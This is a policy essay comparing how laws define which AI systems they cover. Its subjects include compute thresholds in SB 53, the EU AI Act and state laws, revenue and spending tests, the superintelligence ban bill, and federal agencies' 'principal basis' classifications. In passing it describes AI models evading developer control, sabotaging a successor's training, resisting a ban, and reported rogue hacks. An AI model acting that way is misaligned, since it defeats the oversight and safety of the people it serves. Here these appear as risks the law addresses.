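California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, describes the harms that worry its supporters. In the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of these things:

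- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human supervision
- evading the control of its developer or user

Rules about uses would do little to prevent any of this. Someone who wants to build a weapon will ignore a requirement to write an impact assessment, and a model that has escaped its developer's control has no deployer to carry out the duties those rules impose.

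The developer of a powerful model may also be its first heavy user. By August 2026, AI systems were completing 26 per cent of Anthropic's internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent five months earlier, according to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* This work does not involve benefit claimants, job applicants or infrastructure such as dams, so a model could sabotage the training of its successor without falling into a use-based category such as high-impact AI or the EU's high-risk tier.

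### The legal definitions

| Law | Category | Training compute | Other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked 2025) | Dual-use foundation model | Above 10^26 operations, for reporting only | Size, generality and dangerous capabilities |
| EU AI Act (2024) | General-purpose model with systemic risk | Presumed above 10^25 | Capabilities equal to the most advanced models, or designation |
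| California's SB 53 (2025) | Frontier model | Above 10^26 | Generality |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025, since amended) | Frontier model | Above 10^26 | Generality, and a link to New York |
| Illinois's SB 315 (2026) | Frontier model | Above 10^26 | Generality |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act (in force 2026) | AI system with extra safety duties | At least 10^26 | Advanced technology and serious potential effects |

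President Biden's Executive Order 14110 defined a dual-use foundation model by what it could do. The model had to learn from broad data, generally without human labels, contain at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and work in a wide range of contexts. It also had to perform very well at tasks that posed a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify to do so. The order's examples were helping non-experts to make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks and escaping human control by deception. A model with such abilities counted even if it had safeguards, such as refusing to discuss weapons.

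The order required developers to report their training plans, security measures and safety test results to the government. The Commerce Department was supposed to define which models this covered. Until it did, the requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. The threshold for biological data was lower, presumably because even a fairly small model trained on such data might help someone design a pathogen.

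### How the EU presumption works

The EU also starts from capability. A general-purpose model has systemic risk if it is at least as capable as the most advanced models, and the AI Act presumes that it is once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. A company can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can go beyond it:

1. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the line, or of learning that it will cross it.
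2. It can argue in the notification that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, for instance because the model performs well below the best ones. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model stays in the category.
3. The Commission can also designate a model below the line, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. It considers the model's size, training data, test results and number of users, among other things. It presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.
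4. After six months, a provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation.

Providers in this category must test their models, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties have applied since August 2025, though the Commission could not fine providers until August 2026.

The Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems, but the compute threshold was still 10^25 in July 2026, when Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) compared it with the American one. The law firm loosely calls 10^25 the threshold for general-purpose models, but less powerful general-purpose models also have duties, although lighter ones.

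### Three states and South Korea

California, New York and Illinois define a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and their definitions don't mention dangerous capabilities. A foundation model learns from broad data, produces general output and can adapt to many different tasks. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, the Illinois figure mirrors the one in Executive Order 14110. President Biden used that figure as a stopgap, but it is now the three states' only test of how powerful a general model is.

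This leaves out a specialized biology model, however much compute its developer uses, because the model's output isn't general. Executive Order 14110 would have required the developer to report it.

New York's and California's rules differ slightly in scope. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts academic research at New York's accredited universities. Each year from 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the state's definitions, taking account of federal law and international standards.

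In South Korea, a decree under the AI Basic Act sets a compute threshold of 10^26 operations. To be covered, a system must also use the most advanced technology and be capable of seriously affecting people's lives, safety or basic rights. Its developer must assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and have a way to respond to accidents. This category is separate from high-impact AI, which South Korea defines by field of use.

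### The $500 million test

The states divide frontier developers by revenue. A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. California gives the two groups these main duties:

| Duty | Any frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses | Yes | Yes |
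| Report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days | Yes | Yes |
| Publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments | No | Yes |
| Send the state regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of models | No | Yes |

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same revenue test and also requires large developers to have a yearly independent audit from 2028. The auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the audit's result.

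Revenue is a sensible measure of whether a company can afford this work, but a poor measure of how dangerous its models are. A start-up could raise $3 billion and train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations before it has a product to sell. It would be a frontier developer but not a large one, so California wouldn't require it to publish a safety framework. A social media company that trained an identical model would be a large frontier developer from the start because its advertising revenue counts.

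The start-up would have met New York's original test. As first signed, the RAISE Act covered companies that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Legislators later replaced this test with California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. They also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Those penalties apply only to large developers, so the start-up would still have to report a critical safety incident in New York but wouldn't face that fine if it failed to do so.

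### Working out training compute

A developer can estimate training compute with a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a small piece of text, often part of a word. For each token, the model needs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more, for a total of about six. For models that use only part of the network for each token, the formula includes only the active parameters.

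Take a model with 200 billion active parameters and 20 trillion training tokens:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25

This amount of training compute is 2.4 times the EU threshold but only 24 per cent of the American one. The provider would have to notify the European Commission, but California would not class the model as a frontier model. A model with the same number of parameters would cross the EU threshold after training on about 8.3 trillion tokens and the California threshold after about 83 trillion.

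### Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and distillation

After this first stage, developers fine-tune the model on selected examples and use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. The three state laws add the compute for both to the original total. In the example, the developer would need another 7.6 × 10^25 operations to reach 10^26, more than three times what it used at first. Reinforcement learning takes roughly eight operations per parameter per token, because the model has to generate each attempt before training on it. The developer would therefore reach the threshold after about 48 trillion tokens of attempts, assuming it trained on all of them.

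The EU's broader total includes the compute used for fine-tuning and other improvements to the model before release. It also includes the compute used to generate synthetic training data, which the state laws don't mention. Executive Order 14110 referred only to the compute used to train a model and didn't explain how to count later stages. South Korea counts cumulative training compute.

The count gets harder when one company modifies another's model. Suppose a laboratory releases a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, and a start-up downloads it and adds 2 × 10^25 of its own. The total of 1.1 × 10^26 makes the result a frontier model under California's definition. But a frontier developer is someone who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to meet the threshold. If only a company's own compute counts, neither company meets it, and the model has no frontier developer. A court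 might instead credit the start-up with the laboratory's compute, since the definition of a frontier model includes the original training run.

EU rules would already cover the laboratory, because its model is far above 10^25. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, the start-up would take on a provider's duties only if it used more than a third of the original compute, or 3 × 10^25 here.

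A business isn't a frontier developer in New York if it only hosts or licenses someone else's model, or builds applications on it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

Distillation can also keep a capable model below the compute threshold, because training a smaller model on a larger one's output can give it similar abilities with a fraction of the compute. New York's original act covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million, but the amended text has no such clause. The developer of the larger model still has to comply, but another company that distilled it might not have to.

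### Drawing the line by compute

SB 53 directs California's reviewers to prefer definitions that developers can apply early and easily, and that outsiders can verify. A compute threshold does well on all three criteria, because a developer has to budget for chips and electricity months ahead, the test is a single number, and an investigator could compare the company's figure with its cloud bills.

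A high threshold also exempts most of the industry. Crowell & Moring wrote in July 2026 that only a handful of models exceeded 10^26 operations, although analysts expected about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Supporters can use the threshold to identify which companies the government should question, without assuming that every model above it is dangerous, and leave that judgement to later tests.

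This defence depends on compute still predicting capability reasonably well. Even California's legislators expected the filter to miss some risks. They wrote in SB 53 that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might pose significant catastrophic risks in future, and that the state might then need another law.

### Drawing the line by tested capability

A government that fears cyberattacks can test whether a model is good at them. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, takes this approach. It tells officials to develop a classified benchmark of models' advanced cyber capabilities and to set a score above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes the decision after consulting other officials. Developers who take part can give the government access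 to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

A good test would cover a small model that is unusually good at hacking and exclude a huge one that isn't. It would also stay relevant if developers found ways to train models with much less compute. Keeping the test secret has some advantages, because a developer can't train its model to do badly on questions the developer has never seen, and a published list of dangerous skills could help attackers.

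But secrecy makes the category hard to use as law. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported in August that the administration would not publish the framework, leaving the public and much of the industry unsure which models it covered and where the thresholds were. A small laboratory can ask the government whether its own model is covered, but it can't work this out itself. That is tolerable while the scheme is voluntary, but if the government added fines, a company could be punished for breaking a rule it wasn't allowed to read.

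The order's test also covers only hacking, so a model that was poor at hacking but could guide someone through making a nerve agent might never qualify. Any capability test also comes too late to trigger duties at the planning stage. The EU's combination seems better than either test alone, because a compute threshold triggers early notice and a capability test can then settle doubtful cases.

### Drawing the line around the developer

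Ball and Ramakrishnan would cover any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general-purpose AI. The state laws already place duties on developers and require large ones to explain how they protect unreleased models from theft and manage the risks of using models internally. But these laws apply to a company only if it has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations.

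Suppose a company spends $2 billion on research and discovers a method that produces one of the world's best models from 3 × 10^25 operations. The state laws would not apply to the company, but the spending test would have covered it before it made the discovery. This is the best argument for an entity-based rule. Research spending includes salaries, experiments and failed attempts as well as the final training run, so it could still be a fair guide to which companies are at the frontier when efficient methods make compute a bad one. A spending test would also cover the start-up with $3 billion and no revenue, provided it spent the money quickly enough.

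Spending on general-purpose AI would be harder to audit than compute. A company that designs chips, runs a search engine and trains models would have to decide which of its engineers work on general-purpose AI, and it would have a reason to classify them as something else. A legislature could reduce the problem by covering any company that met either the spending test or the compute test, but it would then regulate some companies that spent heavily and had unremarkable models.

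### The superintelligence bill and its precursors

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to prohibit the most powerful systems altogether. They introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026 (ABC News, *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI*, 2026). The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator has set safety rules, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sanders's Senate office earlier that month. Congress has not passed the bill.

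*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines artificial superintelligence in two ways. A system qualifies if it can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity", for example by overthrowing the US government. The first definition sets a surprisingly low bar, because it includes systems that only match human performance, while people normally use "superintelligence" for something far beyond human ability.

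The bill would also ban systems that might lead to superintelligence. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article by Del Schlangen, the bill treats a trait as a "precursor" if it might open the way to superintelligence, and it names six such traits. One is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development. Another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of the six, including inside a company, and both deliberate and reckless violations would be crimes.

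The case for banning precursors to superintelligence is that it gives the government time to act, which neither a revenue test nor an incident report does. If AI systems could build better AI systems with little human help, years of progress might take months. A law that applied only once superintelligence existed would then come too late, because the system might already be able to resist the ban.

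Schlangen objects that the ban would cover AI that people already use. This is a strong objection, because the sponsors themselves said in September that existing models can automate research to build smarter AI. Anthropic's figure of 26 per cent illustrates the same problem. Those systems plainly automate some research, and the bill sets no minimum for how much counts.

A narrower version might work better. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that current automation is close to causing an intelligence explosion, and distinguishes between handing tasks to AI and automating the whole research process. But he thinks a fully closed loop, in which AI improves itself without human oversight, is arguably a more important and tractable target for regulation than compute thresholds or superintelligence. Under a rule against closed loops, a researcher could let an AI system write and run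 an experiment, but a company could not let the system choose, run and approve every step towards its own replacement. Casar has since called for a "skinny bill" on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly builds better AI. He would need to define "recursive self-improvement", which appears once in the current bill without a definition.

### Do these rules neglect present harms?

Some people who work on discrimination and surveillance object that rules for the most powerful models protect the public from possible disasters but ignore injuries that are already happening. The state definitions are good evidence for this. If a frontier model wrongly rejected 100,000 housing applicants because of their race, the harm would not meet SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk, because nobody would have died and the definition doesn't list unfair screening among its incidents. A small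 scoring tool that did the same thing would also fall outside the definition, because it isn't a frontier model.

The usual reply is that a government can regulate both models and their uses, as the EU does. Suppose a company uses a model with systemic risk to build a tool that ranks job applicants. The model's developer has to test the model for dangerous capabilities and give the company technical documents about its abilities and limits. The company has to check the tool for bias, and an employer that uses the tool has to tell applicants. The European Commission justifies the AI Act partly on the grounds that it can be hard to find out whether an AI system has treated someone unfairly in hiring or in an application for benefits. The EU's definition of systemic risk also includes serious effects on fundamental rights, so its rules for models cover more than weapons and cyberattacks.

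American law can also accommodate both. California has separate rules for automated decisions, and the duties in New York's RAISE Act add to those in other laws.

The objection is more convincing as a complaint about priorities. The EU's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the high-risk duties meant to protect job applicants from unfair hiring tools will not apply until at least December 2027. Still, those duties were delayed because technical standards and national regulators were not in place, and dropping the rules for models would not have supplied them.

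## Does the wording of the test decide which systems are covered?

A rule about uses of AI has to specify how much the AI must contribute to a decision for the rule to apply. OMB requires the output to be a "principal basis" for the decision, the EU exempts some systems that do not "materially influence" the outcome, and Canada covers even systems that only support a decision. The wording matters only if a different phrase would lead officials to classify some systems differently.

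The 2025 change in US policy offers a rough way to check whether the wording decides coverage. OMB kept "principal basis" in its definition but dropped the looser test, "control or significantly influence", from its list of presumed uses. If the wording decides coverage, agencies should have stopped flagging some systems that year. They did, but most systems kept their status, and officials sometimes read the same phrase in opposite ways.

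### The inventories before and after

In the table, "flagged" means rights-impacting or safety-impacting in 2024 and high-impact in 2025.

| Inventory | Uses reported | Flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, as of 17 December 2024 | 1,757 | 227 | 12.9% |
| 2024, as of 23 January 2025 | 2,133 | 351 | 16.5% |
| 2025, as of April 2026 | 3,611 | 445 | 12.3% |

The two counts for 2024 come from successive versions of OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2025). The December version did not include the Justice, Education and Transportation departments or the National Credit Union Administration. According to OMB's January table, these four agencies account for all 376 added uses, and Justice alone accounts for the 124 added flags. The late addition of Justice therefore raised the flagged share by more than three percentage points with no change in the test's wording.

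The late submissions also explain why published growth figures differ. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* reports an increase of 105 per cent because it starts from the December count. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) starts from the January count and reports 69 per cent. Brookings' figure is better because it includes the Justice Department in both years.

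Even 69 per cent probably overstates the growth in actual use. NASA's reported uses rose from 18 to 425 after it started to include research and development, and its spokeswoman attributed the rise to this change in reporting, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Without NASA, reported uses grew by about 51 per cent and the flagged share fell from 16.6 to 13.9 per cent. More than a third of the apparent fall in the flagged share comes from NASA's reporting.

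The other agencies did not all move in the same direction.

| Agency | Flagged in 2024 | Flagged in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 145 of 229 (63%) | 215 of 367 (59%) |
| Justice | 124 of 240 (52%) | 114 of 315 (36%) |
| Homeland Security | 34 of 183 (19%) | 51 of 205 active uses (25%) |
| Health and Human Services | 4 of 271 (1%) | 2 of 447 (under 1%) |
| NASA | 0 of 18 | 1 of 425 |

Justice's figures look like what a narrower test would produce, but Homeland Security flagged a larger share than before.

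### Why the comparison is imperfect

Agencies classify their own systems, and their inventories have been unreliable. GAO told fifteen agencies to correct theirs and, in a separate audit, told Homeland Security to start verifying its entries. Brookings found that some agencies listed statistical programming languages such as R as AI uses, occasionally more than once, while others left them out.

Individual systems are also hard to follow from year to year. Each use is supposed to have an identifier, but several agencies omitted them in 2025, and OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) let agencies delete that column from their public inventories. It also let agencies report twenty common uses collectively, such as sorting email and drafting documents, unless a particular use was high-impact. This changed which uses appeared as separate entries.

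The burden of flagging a system changed too. The CIO Council, a body of federal chief information officers, reported that 206 of the 227 uses flagged in December 2024 had received extensions of up to a year. Agencies most often wanted more time to arrange independent evaluations, assess impacts and mitigate new risks. However, Martorana (2025), in *AI in Action*, reported impact assessments for more than 80 per cent of flagged uses and independent evaluations for more than 70 per cent.

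In December 2024, an agency could flag a system, get an extension and keep using it. By April 2026, it had to apply the practices, justify a waiver or stop using the system. An official might have removed a flag in 2026 because of that deadline rather than the new wording, and the totals don't show which.

### The same systems under both wordings

Brookings got closer to a proper comparison by matching uses across the two inventories by agency and name, which produced more than 1,000 matches. Of the matched uses flagged in 2024, agencies still flagged 175 (85 per cent) in 2025 and downgraded the other 32. They also newly flagged eight uses, including some for healthcare billing and diagnosis.

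Agencies justified more than half of the 32 downgrades by saying that the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Those downgrades cover at least 17 systems, or about 8 per cent of the matched uses flagged in 2024. Nine of the 32 were law enforcement uses at the Justice Department, and the downgraded systems included tools that help triage threats at FBI field offices. An agent could rely heavily on such a tool without its output being a principal basis for opening a case.

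This is the best evidence that the wording matters, but it isn't conclusive. "Principal basis" was already in the 2024 definition, so an agency could have used the same argument then to exempt a listed system. Perhaps dropping the looser test made the argument easier to make. Officials in a new administration may also have been more willing to use it.

The 85 per cent figure probably overstates how stable the classifications were. The matched set includes only 207 of the 351 uses flagged in 2024, and it would leave out a system that changed its name as well as its status. A likely example is "Triaging Notice of Concern Submissions", a tool that Health and Human Services flagged in 2024. It processed reports about the safety of children released from the department's care and recommended which to handle first. According to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact’*, the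 2025 inventory has a very similar entry, "Structuring Notice of Concern Data", that no longer mentions priorities and isn't flagged. The downgrade may be fair if the department removed the recommendations, but if it only rewrote the description, the tool still affects the children in the same way.

### One phrase, different answers

Brookings also found that officials applying the same wording to similar systems sometimes disagreed. Two offices at Justice list what appears to be the same tool, PATTERN, which predicts whether prisoners will reoffend, but only one calls it high-impact. At Homeland Security, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) exempted uses whose output was not the "principal basis" for a decision, while Customs and Border Protection called its own uses high-impact even though it noted that the output was not the "sole basis" for any decision. An output can be a principal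 basis without being the only one, so the phrases aren't equivalent, but an official in a hurry could easily confuse them.

The gap between Veterans Affairs and Health and Human Services is harder to interpret. VA runs hospitals, and it told Nextgov (*VA accounts for majority of all agencies’ safety- and rights-impacting AI*) that many of its uses are medical devices cleared by regulators. It had also written an internal document that classified a representative set of uses and explained each classification, which would make its staff more consistent. FedScoop's *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump* describes other agencies' procedures, including a checklist at Energy and a review committee at Transportation.

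Still, some of the omissions at Health and Human Services are hard to explain by its mission. One planned tool would read essays from applicants for health-service scholarships and "do the first cut at scoring". The department flagged the tool in 2024 but didn't even list it as presumed high-impact in 2025.

Federal agencies recorded 110 AI uses as presumed high-impact but determined not to be. Homeland Security listed 46 such uses in January 2026 and Health and Human Services 13, so the two departments probably account for about half. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* describes one of them, Palantir's ELITE, which helps deportation officers extract information from criminal records and warrants. Homeland Security exempted ELITE on the grounds that it only outputs addresses in a standard format, and that these are not a principal basis for any decision about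 a person. That is a reasonable reading of "principal basis", because the grounds for an arrest would come from elsewhere, but a wrong address could still send officers to a stranger's home.

### What agencies did at the April 2026 deadline

For its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done to meet the 3 April deadline.

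- Veterans Affairs completed the safeguard entries for its 90 deployed high-impact uses. It moved four others back to an earlier stage or retired them.
- Energy reclassified two deployed uses as not high-impact, both versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant at Oak Ridge National Laboratory.
- The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reclassified a records management system, and had not yet met all the requirements for its one deployed high-impact use.
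- Labor reported that it had paused or discontinued any use that fell short.
- Homeland Security, Justice, Commerce, Transportation, and Health and Human Services posted no update.

The timing of the reclassifications looks suspicious, because each removed the duty to comply just as that duty took effect. But an office assistant and a records system are the kind of software that an overcautious official might have flagged by mistake. Conversely, Energy's inventory also lists a waiver of independent review for a tool that the department doesn't consider high-impact and that therefore didn't need one.

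Flagging a use as high-impact doesn't guarantee that its safeguards exist. Brookings found that more than 85 per cent of deployed high-impact uses lacked some required information about their safeguards, including uses whose safeguards were still "in process". This figure must predate VA's update, because if all 90 of VA's entries are now complete, the share can't be above about 80 per cent. Agencies sometimes admit that a safeguard is missing, though missing information alone doesn't prove it. Early in 2026, none of the FBI's nine high-impact uses had a completed impact assessment, according to MeriTalk's *DOJ Says AI Use Cases Grew Nearly 31% in 2025*. ICE had been using Mobile Fortify, an app that identifies people from their faces and fingerprints, since May 2025 without a completed assessment.

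Homeland Security finally updated its inventory in July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* reports that Customs and Border Protection downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers without giving a reason, and deleted the safeguard information it had published. The department justified downgrading a visa database with facial recognition by describing it as an advanced search function. It also upgraded an airport security tool to high-impact.

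ICE kept its licence plate reader in the high-impact category but reclassified it from deployed to pilot, although the reader had been operational since September 2025. Limited pilots are exempt from the practices, so an agency can avoid most of the duties without disputing the "principal basis" test.

By early December 2026, OMB did not appear to have published a 2026 inventory, and no outside auditor appeared to have checked the 2025 classifications.

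### Should the test be "principal basis" or "part of the decision"?

Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, told FedScoop that whether an output is a principal basis "can be really hard to tell". She thinks it is much easier to determine whether AI is part of the decision-making process. A reviewer could usually answer that from a description of the workflow, without guessing how much weight an official gave a score. Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings study, calls the current definition "extremely narrow".

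The most detailed defence of "principal basis" is in Kupor's August 2026 memorandum on federal hiring. Kupor asks what "in fact supplies the justification" for a decision. Suppose software summarizes an applicant's documents, and an official checks the originals and would have reached the same result without the summary. The documents justify her decision, so the software isn't high-impact. If she merely repeats the software's reasons for rejecting the applicant, the software is high-impact, even though she signed the rejection.

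This distinction is sensible, and stricter than some agencies' practice, but it creates a dilemma for the agencies Kupor wants to encourage. Hiring takes an average of 87 days, according to OPM's *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, and the target is 80. If officials review every application in full, the software can save them only the time it takes to find the relevant passages. Skipping some of that review would save more time, but it would make the software high-impact.

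Staff cuts make the dilemma worse. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026) quotes Rudolf Rojas, an IT official at the Agriculture Department, as saying that "we just don't have the resources anymore". Rojas was talking mainly about IT and security, but an overworked hiring office could have the same problem. If its staff stopped checking the originals, the software would become high-impact under Kupor's test, even though neither the software nor OMB's wording had changed. The office would then have to notice and report the change in status.

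Defenders of a narrow test object that Friedler's question would cover trivial tools, and taken alone, it would. If a housing official uses AI to tidy her notes on an applicant, AI has become part of the decision, but that use doesn't need an impact assessment.

But OMB could ask Friedler's question only about uses on its presumption list. If all 110 exempted uses came back into the category, the total would rise from 445 to 555, or from 12 to 15 per cent of the inventory. The increase could be larger, because agencies may have left out other systems never recorded as presumed high-impact, such as the scholarship scorer. Even so, the category would cover far less than the whole inventory. Canadian departments have also published few assessments, which suggests that broad wording doesn't necessarily produce a lot of paperwork.

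A better compromise would be to cover any AI that scores, ranks or recommends something about a person in a listed decision, and to exempt named tasks such as formatting and search. It would be easier for an auditor to check what the software does than how much an official relied on it. ELITE would remain a hard case, because it finds addresses and doesn't evaluate anyone.

### Trial classifications under the EU Act

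In *Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023), the German organization appliedAI used the wording of the EU's draft AI Act to classify 106 business uses of AI. It put 18 per cent in the high-risk tier and 42 per cent outside it, and could not classify the remaining 40 per cent. The high-risk share could therefore have been from 18 to 58 per cent, whereas the European Commission had expected 5 to 15 per cent.

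These results are out of date, because the final Act has different exemptions and the Commission has since drafted long guidelines on them. The sample also wasn't representative of European AI. But because the people classifying the systems could answer "unclear", the study shows how much can depend on unclear wording. A US agency has to choose a category for each system in its inventory, so the inventory doesn't show which cases were doubtful.

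### New York City: employers decide for themselves

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. The law requires employers to get a yearly independent bias audit of automated hiring tools, publish a summary and notify candidates. It applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool meets that test if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

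The law applies if an employer gives a tool's score 40 per cent of the weight, an interview 35 per cent and a CV 25 per cent. If the employer raises the interview to 45 per cent and cuts the CV to 15, the law no longer applies, even though the score still counts for 40 per cent. The wording decides coverage here, but only if employers record their weights honestly, and many probably don't use fixed weights.

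*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 students looked for the required documents from 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The researchers could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because an employer that decides its tool is exempt doesn't have to tell anyone. They called this "null compliance".

New York City officials reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the State Comptroller's December 2025 audit of the city's enforcement found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. Both applied the same law, so the difference came from how thoroughly they checked. The city had also relied heavily on complaints and received only two in two years, which isn't surprising because applicants rarely know that a tool has scored them.

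US federal agencies have to put their exemptions in writing. New York could likewise require any employer that considers its scoring tool exempt to publish a short statement of what the tool does and how much its score counts. Investigators would then know which employers had claimed an exemption and could check whether the claim was true.

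## Can a number pick out the most powerful systems?

In 2024, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in *Training Compute Thresholds* that training compute was the best first filter available to regulators. A developer can estimate it in advance, and a large training run is hard to hide because it needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. For years, models trained with more compute had also usually been more capable.

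Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, was much more skeptical of compute thresholds. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she pointed out that small models were already beating much larger ones from a year or two earlier, and she expected fixed thresholds to fail. Evidence from late 2026 supports her about individual models but counts less against using compute to identify companies.

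### Frontier models below the line

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. The total includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum post that links to a clarification by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish.

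California, New York and Illinois all set their threshold at 10^26 training operations. A model trained with less can therefore be among the best in the world and still not be a "frontier model" in any of the three states.

Anthropic almost certainly remains a frontier developer. Kaplan wrote "most", not "all", and Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guesses that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models used more than 10^26 operations while several of its Opus models used less. One model above the threshold is enough, because the definition reproduced in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* covers anyone who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model, with no time limit. Since Anthropic's revenue is far above $500 million, it must publish a safety framework. But SB 53 defines catastrophic risk in terms of frontier models, so the company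 doesn't have to assess that risk for a model below the threshold, however capable the model is.

A company whose models all stay below 10^26 would have no duties under SB 53, even with $50 billion in revenue, because the revenue test applies only to companies that are already frontier developers.

Two other clauses might eventually cover the company. Under one, it becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to take past 10^26 operations, even if it never finishes. Under the other, later training counts toward a model's total, so enough reinforcement learning could push an existing model past the threshold. But the count restarts at zero if the company trains each new model from scratch.

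The EU is better protected, because its threshold is ten times lower and the European Commission can also designate models that fall below it. Many of the Claude models under 10^26 are probably above 10^25.

Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California's SB 53 did not cover a hack by OpenAI's systems. The law treats a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury, so a lower compute threshold would probably have made no difference.

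### How fast a threshold ages

Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. In other words, developers need about a sixth as much compute each year to reach the same capability. If a capability takes 10^26 operations today, then after *t* years it takes

10^26 ÷ 6^*t*

| Years later | Operations needed | Against California's 10^26 | Against the EU's 10^25 |
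|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | On the line | Above |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | Below | Above |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | Below | Below |

At this rate, the compute needed for the capability drops below the EU's threshold after about 15 months. The sixfold yearly drop is an average, and the compute needed for a particular skill could fall faster or slower. Even if it fell only threefold a year, it would drop below the threshold in about two years.

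If California divided its threshold by six every year, the line would fall below 5 × 10^23 after three years and cover companies that had used old methods to produce mediocre models. But a fixed threshold can miss an efficient model and cover a wasteful one in the same year. Compute budgets are also growing, and Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) warns that more models could cross a fixed line over time, which would extend a law meant for a few rich companies to many others.

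Epoch AI, a research group, had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 by June 2025, while the law firm Crowell & Moring found only a handful above 10^26 in July 2026. These outside counts are rough and could be too high, since public estimates of the compute behind Claude models have typically been too high, according to Kaplan. A regulator with access to a company's records could measure compute more accurately, but an outsider relying on published estimates may put a model on the wrong side of the threshold.

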